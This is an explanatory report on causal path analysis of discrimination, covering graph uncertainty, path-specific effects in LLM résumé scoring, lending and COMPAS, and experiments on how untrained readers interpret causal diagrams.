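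Data often can't show which causal graph is correct. Suppose district and savings are related, but not among people with the same income. The data then fit a graph in which district influences income and income influences savings. They fit the reverse chain equally well, and also a graph in which income influences both district and savings. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs for ten variables.

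In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran all three algorithms on the same features of the Adult dataset. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths through variables such as marital status and working hours. GES also found a direct arrow from sex to income, but no path from race. FCI could determine the direction of only one path, from marital status to income. No path from a sensitive attribute to income appeared in all three graphs.

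*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compares graphs produced by four algorithms with one drawn by an expert. The data were the records of 299 heart-failure patients, with gender as the sensitive attribute and death as the target. The best algorithm recovered 10 of the expert's 27 links, if direction is ignored, and added 3 that the expert had not drawn.

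The direct effect of gender on death was −6.9 percentage points with the expert's graph and +3.2 with the graph from FCI. The indirect effect also changed sign, from −4.5 to +5.0. In the FCI graph, ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) was the only mediator left, and the influence of every other variable moved from the indirect effect to the spurious part.

The changes of sign are weaker evidence than they appear. With the expert's graph, the standard deviations of both effects exceeded 39 points, so the sample was too small to distinguish either effect from zero. The expert's graph is also a doubtful standard, since it relied on one specialist and contained loops, which a causal graph can't have. The reclassified variables are more worrying, because they would change the explanation even in a large sample.

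### Why a missing path proves little

GES can find no path from race to income even when race does influence income. The sample may be too small to reveal a weak association, in which case the algorithm removes the link. The influence may also run through something nobody recorded. Zanna and colleagues point out that the Adult dataset has no direct record of discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education.

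Influences can also cancel each other out. Suppose the lender's original program gave the protected group a bonus of 14 points instead of a penalty of 5, so that both groups' approval rates were 55 percent. PC would find no association between group and approval and would delete the arrow, although the program reads the group field on every application. Discovery algorithms generally assume that such exact cancellation never happens, an assumption called *faithfulness*. A lender that adjusts its program to equalise approval rates would violate this assumption on purpose. Many discovery algorithms also assume no hidden common causes and no selection into the data.

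Leaving out a real arrow is usually worse than including a needless one. In Kareem and Çeliktaş's simulated data, removing the direct arrow from sex to approval cut the measured harm from 43 percent to 1 percent, while adding an arrow that didn't belong raised it only from 43 to 44.5 percent. The large drop is almost inevitable, because nobody can measure an effect along an arrow that isn't in the graph. But an extra arrow can also cause problems by turning a feature into a recanting witness, as the arrow from district to income did.

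Valério and colleagues resample the data, learn graphs from each sample and repeat the fairness audit on all of them instead of choosing one graph. In a test with simulated data, they obtained 327 graphs. Adding the background knowledge that the sensitive attribute comes before the other features reduced this to 109 and made the results much steadier. Forbidding an arrow from the attribute to one feature made the results steadier still, but it also lowered the measured unfairness. Agreement among the graphs is not evidence for an assumption like this, because all of them share it.

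*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) describes a variant that gives more weight to graphs that fit the data better. The weighting doesn't help in the district, income and savings example because the competing graphs fit equally well, so an analyst needs outside knowledge, such as whether people moved before or after their incomes changed.

### Checks before relying on a result

Zanna and colleagues recommend recording whether each claim is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. These checks help an analyst decide which it is:

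| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Does any feature lie on both an objectionable and an accepted path? | Models that fit the data equally well divide the effect differently |
| Could something unrecorded affect both a mediator and the target? | A weak hidden cause is enough to reduce the effect to zero |
| Who is missing from the records? | Applicants from one group are much richer than the group as a whole |
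| Do both groups contain people of every kind being compared? | The estimate depends on female husbands |
| Does the observed gap stay the same when the graph changes? | It moves from 19 points to 17 |
| Could the sensitive attribute influence a supposed confounder? | A causal effect turns into a spurious one when the variable is reclassified |
| Did anyone measure a reported zero? | The graph had no arrow there to begin with |
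| Do other defensible graphs give the same answer? | The direct effect changes sign or the main path changes |

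## What path analysis has shown about actual decision systems

Researchers have applied path analysis to résumé screening, mortgage lending and COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Hiring is hard to study this way because employers' files rarely record applicants' sex or race. Experimenters can assign names to résumés at random, but that removes the indirect paths through schooling and experience.

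### Language models as résumé screeners

To keep the indirect paths, *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) used 60,884 artificial résumés that follow US population statistics. The researchers began with employed people aged 18 to 44 in the Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey and took each person's sex, race, age, state and education. They took estimates of years of work experience from a separate survey, which follows households over time. They drew first names from Social Security records to match sex and age, and surnames from census records to match race. Fixed rules then turned each profile into a résumé for a nurse, schoolteacher, software developer, accountant or construction labourer.

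In this dataset, first names depend only on sex and age, so a Black man is no more likely than a white man of the same age to be called Jamal. An audit that uses the dataset will therefore miss the kind of discrimination that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, against applicants with distinctively Black first names.

The graph is the standard fairness model with the mediators split in two:

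- sex → education and experience → score
- sex → name and state → score
- sex → score

Race and age are the confounders. Yu and colleagues class education and experience as *business-necessity* mediators, whose influence an employer may be able to justify. They class name and state as *redlining* mediators, or proxies. A whole state is a poor stand-in for a neighbourhood, however. Because the two kinds of mediator may influence each other, Yu and colleagues average over the two orders in which an analyst could change them. They also ran the analysis with race as the sensitive attribute.

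The target is a score from 0 to 100 that a model gives after reading a job description and a résumé. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the résumés as text. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read them as images, with and without an artificial photo of the applicant. These are all older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

This made 120 tests. Yu and colleagues counted an effect as present if its 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. In 53 tests, qualifications and proxies both carried an effect. In six, the only effect ran through qualifications, and in another six it ran only through proxies. Here are some of the results for sex, in points, with positive numbers favouring men:

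| Model and occupation | Total effect | Direct | Name and state | Education and experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.03 | −0.88 | −0.78 | +1.63 |
| Llama 3.1, schoolteachers | +0.98 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.83 |
| Gemini (text), accountants | +1.08 | +5.25 | −6.21 | +2.03 |
| InternVL2, construction labourers, no photo | +0.07 | +0.14 | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| InternVL2, construction labourers, photo | +7.16 | +7.36 | −0.39 | +0.19 |

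The most striking but least secure finding comes from Yu and colleagues, who found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests without photos, although the résumés didn't state anyone's sex or race. They conclude that the models infer sex and race from clues such as names and education. But name and education are mediators in their graph, so any influence through them should be indirect, and a model that sees only the résumé can't respond to sex except through such clues.

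The most likely explanation is that the analysis used coarser information than the models did. It grouped first names as typically male, typically female or neutral, and grouped states into four regions. The direct effect could then include any influence of finer differences between names. Few men have typically female names, so it is also hard to estimate what would happen if sex changed and the name stayed the same. FairMind had the same problem with female husbands. The result for Gemini and accountants, with large effects in opposite directions, is what one would expect from an analysis that can't separate sex from name.

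Photos create a direct path because they show the applicant's sex and the graph has no mediator for them. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. For InternVL2 and construction labourers, it rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points. An employer can prevent this by removing the photos.

### When the overall gap misleads

In GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers, men gained 1.6 points through education and experience, and women gained almost exactly as much through the other two paths, so an auditor who looked only at the total effect would find nothing wrong. The division between those two paths is doubtful for the reasons above, but their sum doesn't depend on it. The model seems to have favoured women slightly over men with similar qualifications, which offset the men's advantage in qualifications.

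A difference of one or two points out of 100 can determine who gets an interview if many applicants have similar scores and the employer sees only the top few.

This kind of cancellation occurred in only 6 of the 120 tests, but it also appears in lending data. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) reports an analysis of mortgage records with no overall gap, but with a direct effect of 3 percentage points and a spurious effect of about 1.7 points in the opposite direction. These effects don't quite cancel, so the estimates are rough. In another analysis of mortgage records, the direct effect of race was 5.5 points, although the gap was only 4. In both cases, a lender that reported only its approval rates would have understated the direct effect.

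### COMPAS predictions and actual reoffending

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, split the racial gap in the COMPAS data twice. In one analysis, the target was the prediction made by Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS. In the other, it was whether the person actually reoffended within two years. Both use the standard fairness model, with three routes from race to the target:

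- race → target
- race → juvenile offences, prior offences and degree of charge → target
- race ↔ sex and age → target

The double-headed arrow stands for the model's dashed line. The table shows the differences in rates between non-white and white defendants in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error. Positive numbers mean that non-white defendants had the higher rate.

| Part of the gap | Predicted to reoffend | Actually reoffended |
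|---|---|---|
| Direct | +6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.1 ± 2.6 |
| Indirect | +7.7 ± 1.5 | +5.1 ± 1.2 |
| Spurious | +3.8 ± 1.6 | +3.2 ± 1.5 |
| Sum | +17.5 | +8.2 |

The gap in predictions is about twice the gap in reoffending, and the direct effect accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. Once age, sex and criminal record are taken into account, race has no detectable effect on reoffending, but it still raises the chance of a prediction of reoffending.

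Plečko and Bareinboim conclude too quickly that the predictions "clearly violate the disparate treatment doctrine." The COMPAS questionnaire doesn't ask about race, but it asks about many things that their graph leaves out, such as work and housing. Their analysis counts any influence of race through those answers as direct, although in law it would look more like disparate impact. The result also depends on the graph, since Rho and colleagues attributed the whole gap in scores to the spurious part.

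*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) attributes about 85 percent of the spurious effect on reoffending to age, presumably because the non-white defendants were younger on average, and the rest to sex. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a legal study, uses three causal methods and also finds racial bias in COMPAS, but these methods estimate average effects and don't divide the gap by path.

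### Error rates and feature importances

The news organisation ProPublica, which made the COMPAS data public in 2016, compared error rates for Black and white defendants. According to Rho and colleagues, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for white defendants. It wrongly rated white defendants as lower risk 48 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for Black defendants.

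These error rates show who suffers from the program's mistakes, which a path analysis of the predictions can't show because it doesn't use what each person went on to do. But the rates don't show whether the difference comes from age, criminal record or something else, so they give a court little idea of what to change.

Plečko and Bareinboim use paths to connect two other group metrics. *Statistical parity* requires the program to make each prediction at the same rate for every group. *Predictive parity* requires people with the same prediction to reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group. A program generally can't satisfy both if the groups reoffend at different rates.

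They propose judging one path at a time. An unacceptable path should have no effect on the prediction, and an acceptable one should have the same effect on the prediction as on real outcomes. Rejecting every path leads to statistical parity, and accepting every path leads to predictive parity. They imagine a court that accepts the use of age and sex but rejects the other two paths. COMPAS then passes the test for the spurious part, where 3.8 and 3.2 points are too close to tell apart, and fails it for the direct and indirect parts. This test is stricter than calling criminal record a resolving variable, because even a court that accepted criminal record could ask why it adds 7.7 points to the gap in predictions but only 5.1 to the gap in reoffending.

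A *feature-importance list* ranks a program's inputs by how much they change its output. For the imaginary lender's original rule, the three methods give these results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Group rates | 55 percent of the comparison group approved, against 36 percent of the protected group |
| Feature importances | Income changes the chance of approval by 40 points, district by 15, group by 5 |
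| Path effects | Income accounts for 8 points of the gap, district for 6, group for 5 |

One group's rate is 65 percent of the other's, which would fail the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in US employment law that one group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of another's. Failing the rule indicates a problem but doesn't identify its source. District looks minor next to income in the importance list, but it contributes almost as much to the gap because the groups differ more in where they live than in what they earn.

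An importance list can also describe the program correctly without explaining a gap in outcomes. In Zhang and Bareinboim's hiring example, the company ignores religion, and the gap between believers and non-believers comes entirely from education. An importance measure called Quantitative Input Influence correctly gives religion a score of zero. A court would still have to find the source of the gap and decide whether the job requires that much education.

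### From a measured effect to a repair

After measuring the paths in COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim built a predictor without the direct and indirect effects. Its remaining effects add up to a gap of about 2 points, down from 17.5. But a given prediction differed more in meaning between the two groups than it had with Northpointe's version. The adjustment also didn't change policing or poverty, so the gap in actual reoffending remained.

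Removing an effect can also make predictions less accurate. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) measures this loss for each effect on the COMPAS data. Removing the indirect effect caused a loss of about 12 percent in the predictor's ability to rank people who reoffend above people who don't, and reduced the gap by 5 points. Removing the spurious effect reduced that ability by 6 percent and the gap by 3 points. Removing the direct effect caused almost no loss of accuracy. A court would need to know more than the size of each effect to decide which of these trade-offs is worth making.

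The effect of repairing a score can also be lost when someone turns the score into a decision. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that used to hire 49 percent of female applicants and 51 percent of male applicants. A program learns these rates accurately and gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man a score of 0.51. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, widening the gap in hiring rates from 2 percentage points to 100.

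In an analysis of COMPAS, a cutoff at 50 percent contributed to the direct, indirect and spurious parts of the gap. The researchers therefore want courts to specify whether a cutoff may widen a gap along a path the courts have accepted. Either way, an auditor should measure the effects on both the score and the final decision.

### Why a causally fair rule can be worse for everyone

Suppose a college has a limited number of places and knows each applicant's race and test score. Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues use this example in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* to ask what happens when a decision rule has to satisfy a causal definition of fairness. The people with a say in admissions all want more graduates. They are also neutral or favourable towards admitting more students from an under-represented group, but differ in how much they care about it. The value of admitting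 an applicant is

P(graduates if admitted | race, score) + λG,

where G is 1 for applicants from the under-represented group and 0 for everyone else. The weight λ is zero or more and varies from person to person.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every possible population of applicants, a rule that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is *strongly Pareto dominated*. This means the college could adopt another rule that all of these people would prefer, without admitting more students. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, each causally fair rule they tested had an alternative that produced both more graduates and more students from the under-represented group.

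This is because everyone agrees on how to rank applicants within each group. The best rules therefore admit the top-ranked applicants in each group, with a separate cutoff for each group. A causal fairness condition adds a requirement that these cutoffs would meet only by coincidence.

In the simulation, counterfactual fairness required the college to admit people by lottery. Under this definition, an applicant's chance of admission must equal the average chance of the people she might have been in the other group. If the applicant with the highest chance could have had any test score as a member of the other group, her chance must equal an average that includes everyone in that group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have that same chance. Everyone in her own group must then have it too, because their chances are averages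 of the same numbers. The college therefore can't select by test score, though it could select by age if it knew applicants' ages and race had no influence on age.

The general result assumes that everyone agrees on which applicants are worth admitting and on the ranking within each group, and that no large set of applicants has exactly the same value to the college. The lottery argument also assumes that changing an applicant's race could lead to any test score. If it would instead change every score by the same number of points, the college could set cutoffs that differ by that number. The income adjustment described earlier relies on such a constant difference, but Nilforoshan and colleagues think race affects test scores in more complicated ways. The lottery argument also fails if the condition applies only to averages over broader sets of applicants, although better alternatives usually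 still exist.

One reply is that the theorem doesn't show how much better the alternative is, and the difference could be tiny. The theorem also covers only rules that satisfy the condition exactly, so it doesn't apply if a regulator tolerates effects of up to 5 points. Its model assumes that everyone cares only about graduation and diversity, which leaves out people who value equal treatment for its own sake. And the better rules generally use race openly, which US colleges have not been allowed to do since the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023.

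None of this counts against measuring path effects. Plecko and Bareinboim cite the result as a reason to study decisions as well as predictions. Nilforoshan and colleagues propose that the college state its goals, estimate the consequences of each possible rule and choose the rule it prefers. This also takes causal reasoning, since the college has to predict how applicants would fare if admitted. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions are difficult.

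## How people without training read causal diagrams

A path-by-path explanation like the one for COMPAS helps a judge or a defendant only if they can follow the diagram behind it. Psychologists have studied how people with no training in causal inference use such diagrams, but none of the experiments described here was about discrimination. The participants gave advice on diets, savings and diabetes, or solved problems about aliens and horses' hooves. They usually chose what someone should do next, whereas a reader of the lender's graph must judge a decision the lender has already made. Everything below about how people would read a graph of discrimination is therefore inferred from experiments on other tasks.

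### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 US adults to advise Jane, a new college student who wants to avoid gaining weight. The options were a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding her friends and watching less television. Of the people who saw only the question, 88.8 percent chose the diet, which the researchers counted as correct. So did 82.7 percent of those who also read a short text about the causes of weight gain, and 80.1 percent of those who saw the same information as a diagram. Both groups did worse than the people who saw only the question, though the difference between text and diagram could be due to chance.

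The wrong answers suggest that people used the diagram. The share recommending the weekly walk rose from 9.1 to 14.5 percent, and the share telling Jane to avoid her friends rose from 0.9 to 4.4 percent. Both answers matched part of the diagram, which showed exercise as a cause of healthy weight and social life as an indirect influence. But a weekly walk was less exercise than the amount recommended in the diagram.

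In a second experiment, participants decided what Bob, who has type 2 diabetes, should do about a Friday dinner at a fast-food restaurant. A diagram raised correct answers from 69.9 to 86.6 percent among participants without diabetes. Among the 23 participants with type 2 diabetes, correct answers fell from 61.5 percent (eight of 13) without the diagram to 50.0 percent (five of 10) with it, but the fall is weak evidence because the group was so small.

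The gain among people without diabetes appeared again when Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment. It was smaller with a different diabetes question and could have been due to chance. On a question about retirement savings, causal information lowered correct answers from 70.3 to 58.0 percent, and having made retirement investments made no detectable difference. This complicates the idea that personal experience keeps people from benefiting from causal information, since feeling familiar with a subject may be enough.

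Most people feel familiar with lending, hiring and crime, and many have firm views about race and sex. This suggests that they would read a graph of discrimination more like the graph about weight than the one about diabetes, so even an accurate graph could leave some of them with a worse answer than they started with.

Diagrams also changed how confident people were. The share who felt very confident fell from 82.6 to 69.5 percent on the weight question, but among people without diabetes it rose from 41.7 to 68.8 percent on the diabetes question. That group's accuracy rose too, but the diagram they saw was accurate. If an inaccurate diagram raises confidence in the same way, a graph that wrongly makes relationship status a confounder would increase confidence most among the readers least able to spot the mistake.

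When Zheng and colleagues used invented subjects, such as robots that make music when they see certain colours, people answered about 80 percent of the questions correctly. With the same kinds of information about diabetes and retirement, people answered 57.5 percent correctly with text and 65.2 percent with a diagram. Difficulty with arrows doesn't explain these lower scores.

### What people add to the diagram

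Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, asked 337 people four questions about health and money and had them explain their answers. Accuracy was 61.6 percent with no causal information, 53.5 percent when the information was given as text and 50.1 percent when it was given as a diagram.

Participants gave many reasons that weren't in the diagrams. One participant chose exercise over medication because they felt that "we're overmedicating people." One thought a healthy diet was the hardest option to keep up, while another thought it was one of the easiest. A third accepted that social pressure at college leads to drinking, but objected that students control their own minds and can decline.

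Readers could easily raise the same objection to the lender's graph. A reader might accept the arrow from group to district, since landlords turn people away, and still feel that applicants chose where to live. That reader has understood the arrow but has also made a separate judgment, perhaps without noticing, that the path is excusable.

People whose beliefs partly matched the text tended to answer less accurately than those who saw no match. With diagrams, those who said they had relied only on the information provided did best. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that partial agreement is hard because people have to reconcile two accounts. The study was exploratory and these are only associations, but they suggest that someone who already believes in the path through income and doubts the one through district may find the lender's graph harder to use than someone with no opinion about either.

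Thinking that one knows a subject seems to be a handicap in itself. *Understanding the Impact of Metacognitive Ability on Decision-Making with Causal Diagrams* (Korshakova and Kleinberg, 2025) found, in an experiment on managing diabetes, that actual knowledge was associated with better decisions and perceived knowledge with worse ones. An experienced loan officer may have a lot of both, so this finding doesn't predict whether the officer would read the graph better or worse than an applicant.

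Expectations also affect how strong a causal link looks. In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), 92 people rated how strongly one thing causes another for 56 pairs, such as alcohol consumption and liver disorders, without seeing any data. Another 229 people then saw the pairs in ordinary charts. They perceived more causation in the pairs that the first group had rated highly, and for those pairs the strength of the association in the chart affected their judgements less.

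The researchers used bar charts, line charts and scatterplots rather than causal graphs, and they measured expectations as an average for each pair, not for each person. If individual readers behave the same way, a figure of 5 points beside the arrow from group to approval would change the minds of people who expected no discrimination more than those of people who expected a lot.

### How much to show

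The diagram about Jane's weight covered several possible decisions, and people may have struggled to tell which part mattered for hers. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, tested this by cutting diagrams down to the path that led to the correct answer. They began with questions about weight and then used twelve topics, including buying a house, saving money and raising funds for a cat's dental surgery. The full diagrams for the twelve topics had 12 variables and 12 to 16 arrows. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

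| Questions | No diagram | Relevant path only | Relevant path plus two variables | Full diagram, path highlighted | Full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 68.3 | 84.1 | – | – | 68.1 |
| Twelve topics | 59.0 | 72.5 | – | – | 60.4 |
| Weight | 65.4 | – | – | 75.7 | 61.5 |
| Twelve topics | 65.8 | – | – | 81.1 | 65.1 |
| Twelve topics | 54.0 | 74.6 | 63.3 | – | 58.6 |

People never did clearly better with a full diagram than with no diagram. Showing them only the relevant path helped every time, and highlighting that path within the full diagram clearly helped on the twelve topics. Adding two variables to a small diagram removed more than half of its benefit, and the remaining benefit could have been due to chance. This happened even though the added variables should have made the question easier by helping to rule out a wrong answer.

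The lender's graph and the standard fairness model are both small, but a graph of all the features in a real credit model would be at least as crowded as the full diagrams in these experiments, so most untrained readers would probably learn little from it.

The success of the small diagrams may not carry over to discrimination, because the researchers knew the right answer and kept only its causes. Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, objects that such tasks mainly required people to find the variable that matched the correct option. In discrimination cases, the dispute is often entirely about which path is relevant. A lender could publish a graph of group → income → approval that is accurate for the path it shows and that readers would probably understand very well, but that leaves out 11 points of the 19-point gap.

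People without training might not ask for a full causal diagram. When Kleinberg and Marsh let 800 people choose how much information to see, people chose the full diagram only 14 percent of the time, the smallest diagram 42 percent of the time and no diagram 21 percent of the time. Accuracy was 80.2 percent when people had chosen the smallest diagram, 69.7 percent with the full one and 64.6 percent with none. Since people chose for themselves, the diagrams may not have caused all of these differences.

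More confident people were slightly less accurate overall, and confidence was highest when people declined a diagram. Participants with graduate education did worse than others with the smallest diagrams, answering 65 percent correctly compared with 79 percent for people with a bachelor's degree. Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that highly educated people may distrust a simple picture, though nobody has shown that this was the reason. A judge might react the same way to a graph with three paths.

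### More detail about each step

The wrong options in these experiments were often silly, such as getting takeout pizza to lose weight, so people hardly needed a diagram to reject them. Müller gave 47 people a harder choice among treatments for horses' diseased hooves, a subject none of them knew. In one problem, an overgrown hoof wall acts as a lever that tears the neighbouring tissue, and bacteria then infect the cracks. Trimming the wall removes the cause, while disinfecting the cracks treats the symptom. Another treatment acts several steps earlier, on a different part of the hoof.

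The simplest diagram had a single link showing whether a treatment helped, and the most detailed was a network of 18 to 20 boxes with the treatment's path highlighted. With no causal information, 53 percent of participants chose to treat the symptom. This fell to 38 percent when they learned only which treatments helped, and was 47 percent at each of the three higher levels of detail. The number who chose the earliest-acting treatment rose from two with no causal information to eleven with the full network, but treating the symptom remained the most popular choice throughout.

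Müller didn't test the differences in choices statistically, and disinfecting an infected hoof is sensible even if it isn't enough. Still, the result suggests that explaining more fully how landlords, schools and banks link group to district would do little to change which remedy people prefer. Many would probably still favour the remedy closest to the decision, such as adding points to the protected group's scores, over dropping the district penalty or changing the housing market.

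Some participants said afterwards that they had mainly checked whether a link ended in an arrowhead or in the symbol for blocking. People who read a graph of discrimination this way would look only for an arrow from group to approval, and would take it as an accusation however small the effect.

### Long paths and first causes

People often assume that an influence fades as it passes from one variable to the next, even when it does not. Müller describes experiments by White that found this, and others by Stephan and colleagues in which people judged a causal relation to be weaker after the steps explaining how it worked were added. They apparently took these steps for extra obstacles. In Müller's own study, people rated the helpful treatments 3.9 on average, on a scale from −5 to 5, when the diagram showed only that the treatments helped, and 3.4 when it showed the whole network.

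The number of arrows in a path doesn't determine the size of its effect. Influence can fade along a path. If two independent steps each work 90 percent of the time, both work only 81 percent of the time. But under the lender's original rule, the direct path is the shortest and accounts for the least of the gap. Readers who assume that influence fades with each arrow would probably expect it to account for the most.

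A more detailed graph could also mislead readers without training. Suppose the analyst replaces group → district with group → refusals by landlords → district. The path now has three arrows instead of two and may look weaker, although its effect is the same. A lender could exploit this by adding detail to a path it wanted to seem unimportant.

Other experiments found the opposite tendency, a preference for the first cause in a chain. Kleinberg and Marsh asked people to advise Daniel, who is overweight and likes to watch television and cook at weekends. Without a diagram, 96 percent said he should add vegetables to his recipes and 1 percent said he should fast-forward through the commercials. When the diagram showed only a chain from food advertisements to diet to weight, 44 percent recommended fast-forwarding, compared with 12 percent when it showed the full set of causes.

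Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that the first variable stands out in a short chain, whereas a large diagram divides readers' attention among many distant causes. If that is right, how an analyst crops a graph could affect whom readers blame. Readers who see only group → district → approval might think first of housing discrimination, for which the lender can disclaim responsibility, while those who see the full graph might focus on the last step, where the lender penalises the district. No experiment described here tested blame, so this extrapolates well beyond the data.

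### Holding a mediator fixed

The direct effect depends on the rule that if a cause works only through a mediator, fixing the mediator blocks its influence. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews the evidence that people often fail to apply this rule. In a 2014 study, Rehder told participants that three variables formed a chain and that the middle one had a fixed value. Participants still thought the final effect was more likely when the first cause was present.

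People do better when the task is abstract and they only have to choose between models. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen, about two-thirds of participants consistently picked the right model when this required seeing that a fixed mediator blocks a path. The rest did not, even though they could earn more by choosing correctly.

Suppose the lender removes group from its program's inputs, so that only district and income affect approval. Two applicants with the same district and income then have the same chance of approval, whatever their groups. Rehder's result suggests that many readers would still expect the applicant from the protected group to be less likely to be approved, and would infer direct discrimination, which the graph rules out.

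People may make this error because they imagine connections that the diagram leaves out. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a study by Park and Sloman in which participants learned that intense sunlight makes people in Africa wear both sunglasses and long sleeves. Logically, once we know that someone lives there, the absence of long sleeves should not change our estimate of whether they wear sunglasses. But across several examples like this, participants' estimates for one effect fell from 75.8 to 66.5 when they learned that the other was absent. The estimates fell less, from 75.1 to 72.0, when the two effects had different explanations, for example because the sleeves protected against malaria. Participants seem to have suspected that whatever had prevented one effect had prevented the other too.

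A reader who suspects that the graph omits a path from group to approval is being sensible if a loan officer makes the decision, but is mistaken if a program makes it and the graph shows all the program's inputs. Untrained readers can't be expected to know which case applies. No single explanation accounts for all the errors in which readers assume a path that isn't shown, and some of these errors occur with purely abstract variables.

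When people learn that one cause was present, they should often become less confident that another was responsible, but they usually adjust too little. For example, suppose a rejected applicant from the protected group lives in a high-score district. Under the lender's original rule, had the program read the other group in her file, she would have had about a 14 percent chance of approval with a high income and about a 7 percent chance with a low one. A reader who learns that her income is low would probably become less suspicious of the group field, but by less than half.

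### Mistaking the program for the world

The features a program uses to predict something need not cause it. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people mistake such features for causes. Participants had to advise Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some learned that an AI system had predicted that he earned less than £30,000, and some also read explanations, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. The study's nine features included having a degree, wearing expensive clothes and renting a penthouse.

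In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who read the explanations were more willing than those who saw only the prediction to recommend that Tom act on the features, but no more likely to think that the features were associated with high salaries. The explanations had apparently changed their beliefs about what causes a high salary. The effect was small, and it did not appear for having a degree or working in a particular sector, which people already regarded as causes.

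In a second experiment, with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn added a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations were about those correlations. People who read the note were less willing to recommend the actions, and their answers were close to those of people who had seen no explanation.

The participants read sentences, not graphs, but the same confusion would do more harm in a case like COMPAS. Plečko and Bareinboim found that race had a direct effect on the program's predictions but no detectable direct effect on actual reoffending. A reader who sees an arrow from race to "predicted to reoffend" could conclude that race makes people reoffend, and so pick up the very bias the explanation was meant to expose.

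### Words beside the graph

In *Once Upon A Time In Visualization*, Choudhry, Sharma and colleagues (2020) tested whether a written narrative helps people read a causal diagram. They analysed answers from 134 people, who saw either causal graphs or Hasse diagrams, which lay out events along a timeline. Some also received a narrative describing either the changes at each step or their cumulative result. Letters stood for the variables, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

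Overall, participants answered only 51.6 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Those given narratives did better with both kinds of diagram, and the group given a causal graph with a step-by-step narrative did best. The narratives helped most with questions about which variable had the most influence and how a variable changed over time. The improvement was smaller for the hardest graphs, which had 9 to 12 variables. Reading the narratives added about 24 seconds for every two questions.

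These graphs showed quantities rising and falling over time, which a graph of discrimination normally doesn't. Still, asking which variable has the most influence is like asking which path accounts for most of a gap. A short explanation of each of the lender's three paths would therefore probably help readers rank them, while commentary on a dozen features would help less.

Whether text or a diagram works better also depends on the shape of the graph. In one of Zheng and colleagues' puzzles, aliens passed thoughts along a chain, and 78.6 percent of people answered correctly with text, compared with 70.2 percent with a diagram. In the puzzle about musical robots, where some causes had more than one effect, 81.1 percent answered correctly with a diagram, compared with 69.4 percent with text. If this holds for discrimination, a sentence would be enough to explain the single chain group → district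 → approval, and a diagram would be more useful for showing that group also affects approval in other ways.

People who have both a causal graph and text seem to use them for different purposes. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* (2026) describes 24 participants who could move freely among causal graphs, direct explanations and stories. They used the graphs and numerical results to orient themselves, and turned to the text when they were unsure of an arrow's direction, did not know how a link worked or had to weigh several paths against each other. Readers of the lender's graph would have to weigh paths as soon as they compared district with income. This suggests that the wording of the text would matter most where the lender and the applicant are most likely to disagree.

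## What users understood in tools that display causal graphs of bias

Several research groups have built software that shows people a causal graph of the data behind a decision, usually to help them look for bias. Studies of these tools are closer to the lender's case than the experiments on diets and diabetes. They also make it possible to compare *felt understanding* (how well people think they follow a display) with *measured understanding* (how well they answer questions about it).

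### The first tools

*Silva* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a tool of the same name, mainly for people who build machine-learning models. A causal discovery algorithm draws the graph. The user marks features as sensitive, trains models on different sets of features and compares their scores on five fairness metrics. Yan and colleagues report that people using Silva found sources of social bias efficiently and that the tool worked better than comparable software.

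Their worked example shows how easily a graph can persuade someone. An imaginary government analyst believes that sex directly affects whether people reoffend. The graph instead shows an arrow from sex to prior offences, and the analyst takes this as a correction. But the algorithms that infer causal graphs from data can miss real links, so the analyst should have continued to treat a direct effect as possible.

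A follow-up, *Understanding User Sensemaking in Machine Learning Fairness* (Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski, 2021), found that tools for open exploration led people to form and test hypotheses. Tools that made recommendations gave people quick answers that satisfied them, but they saw less of the information.

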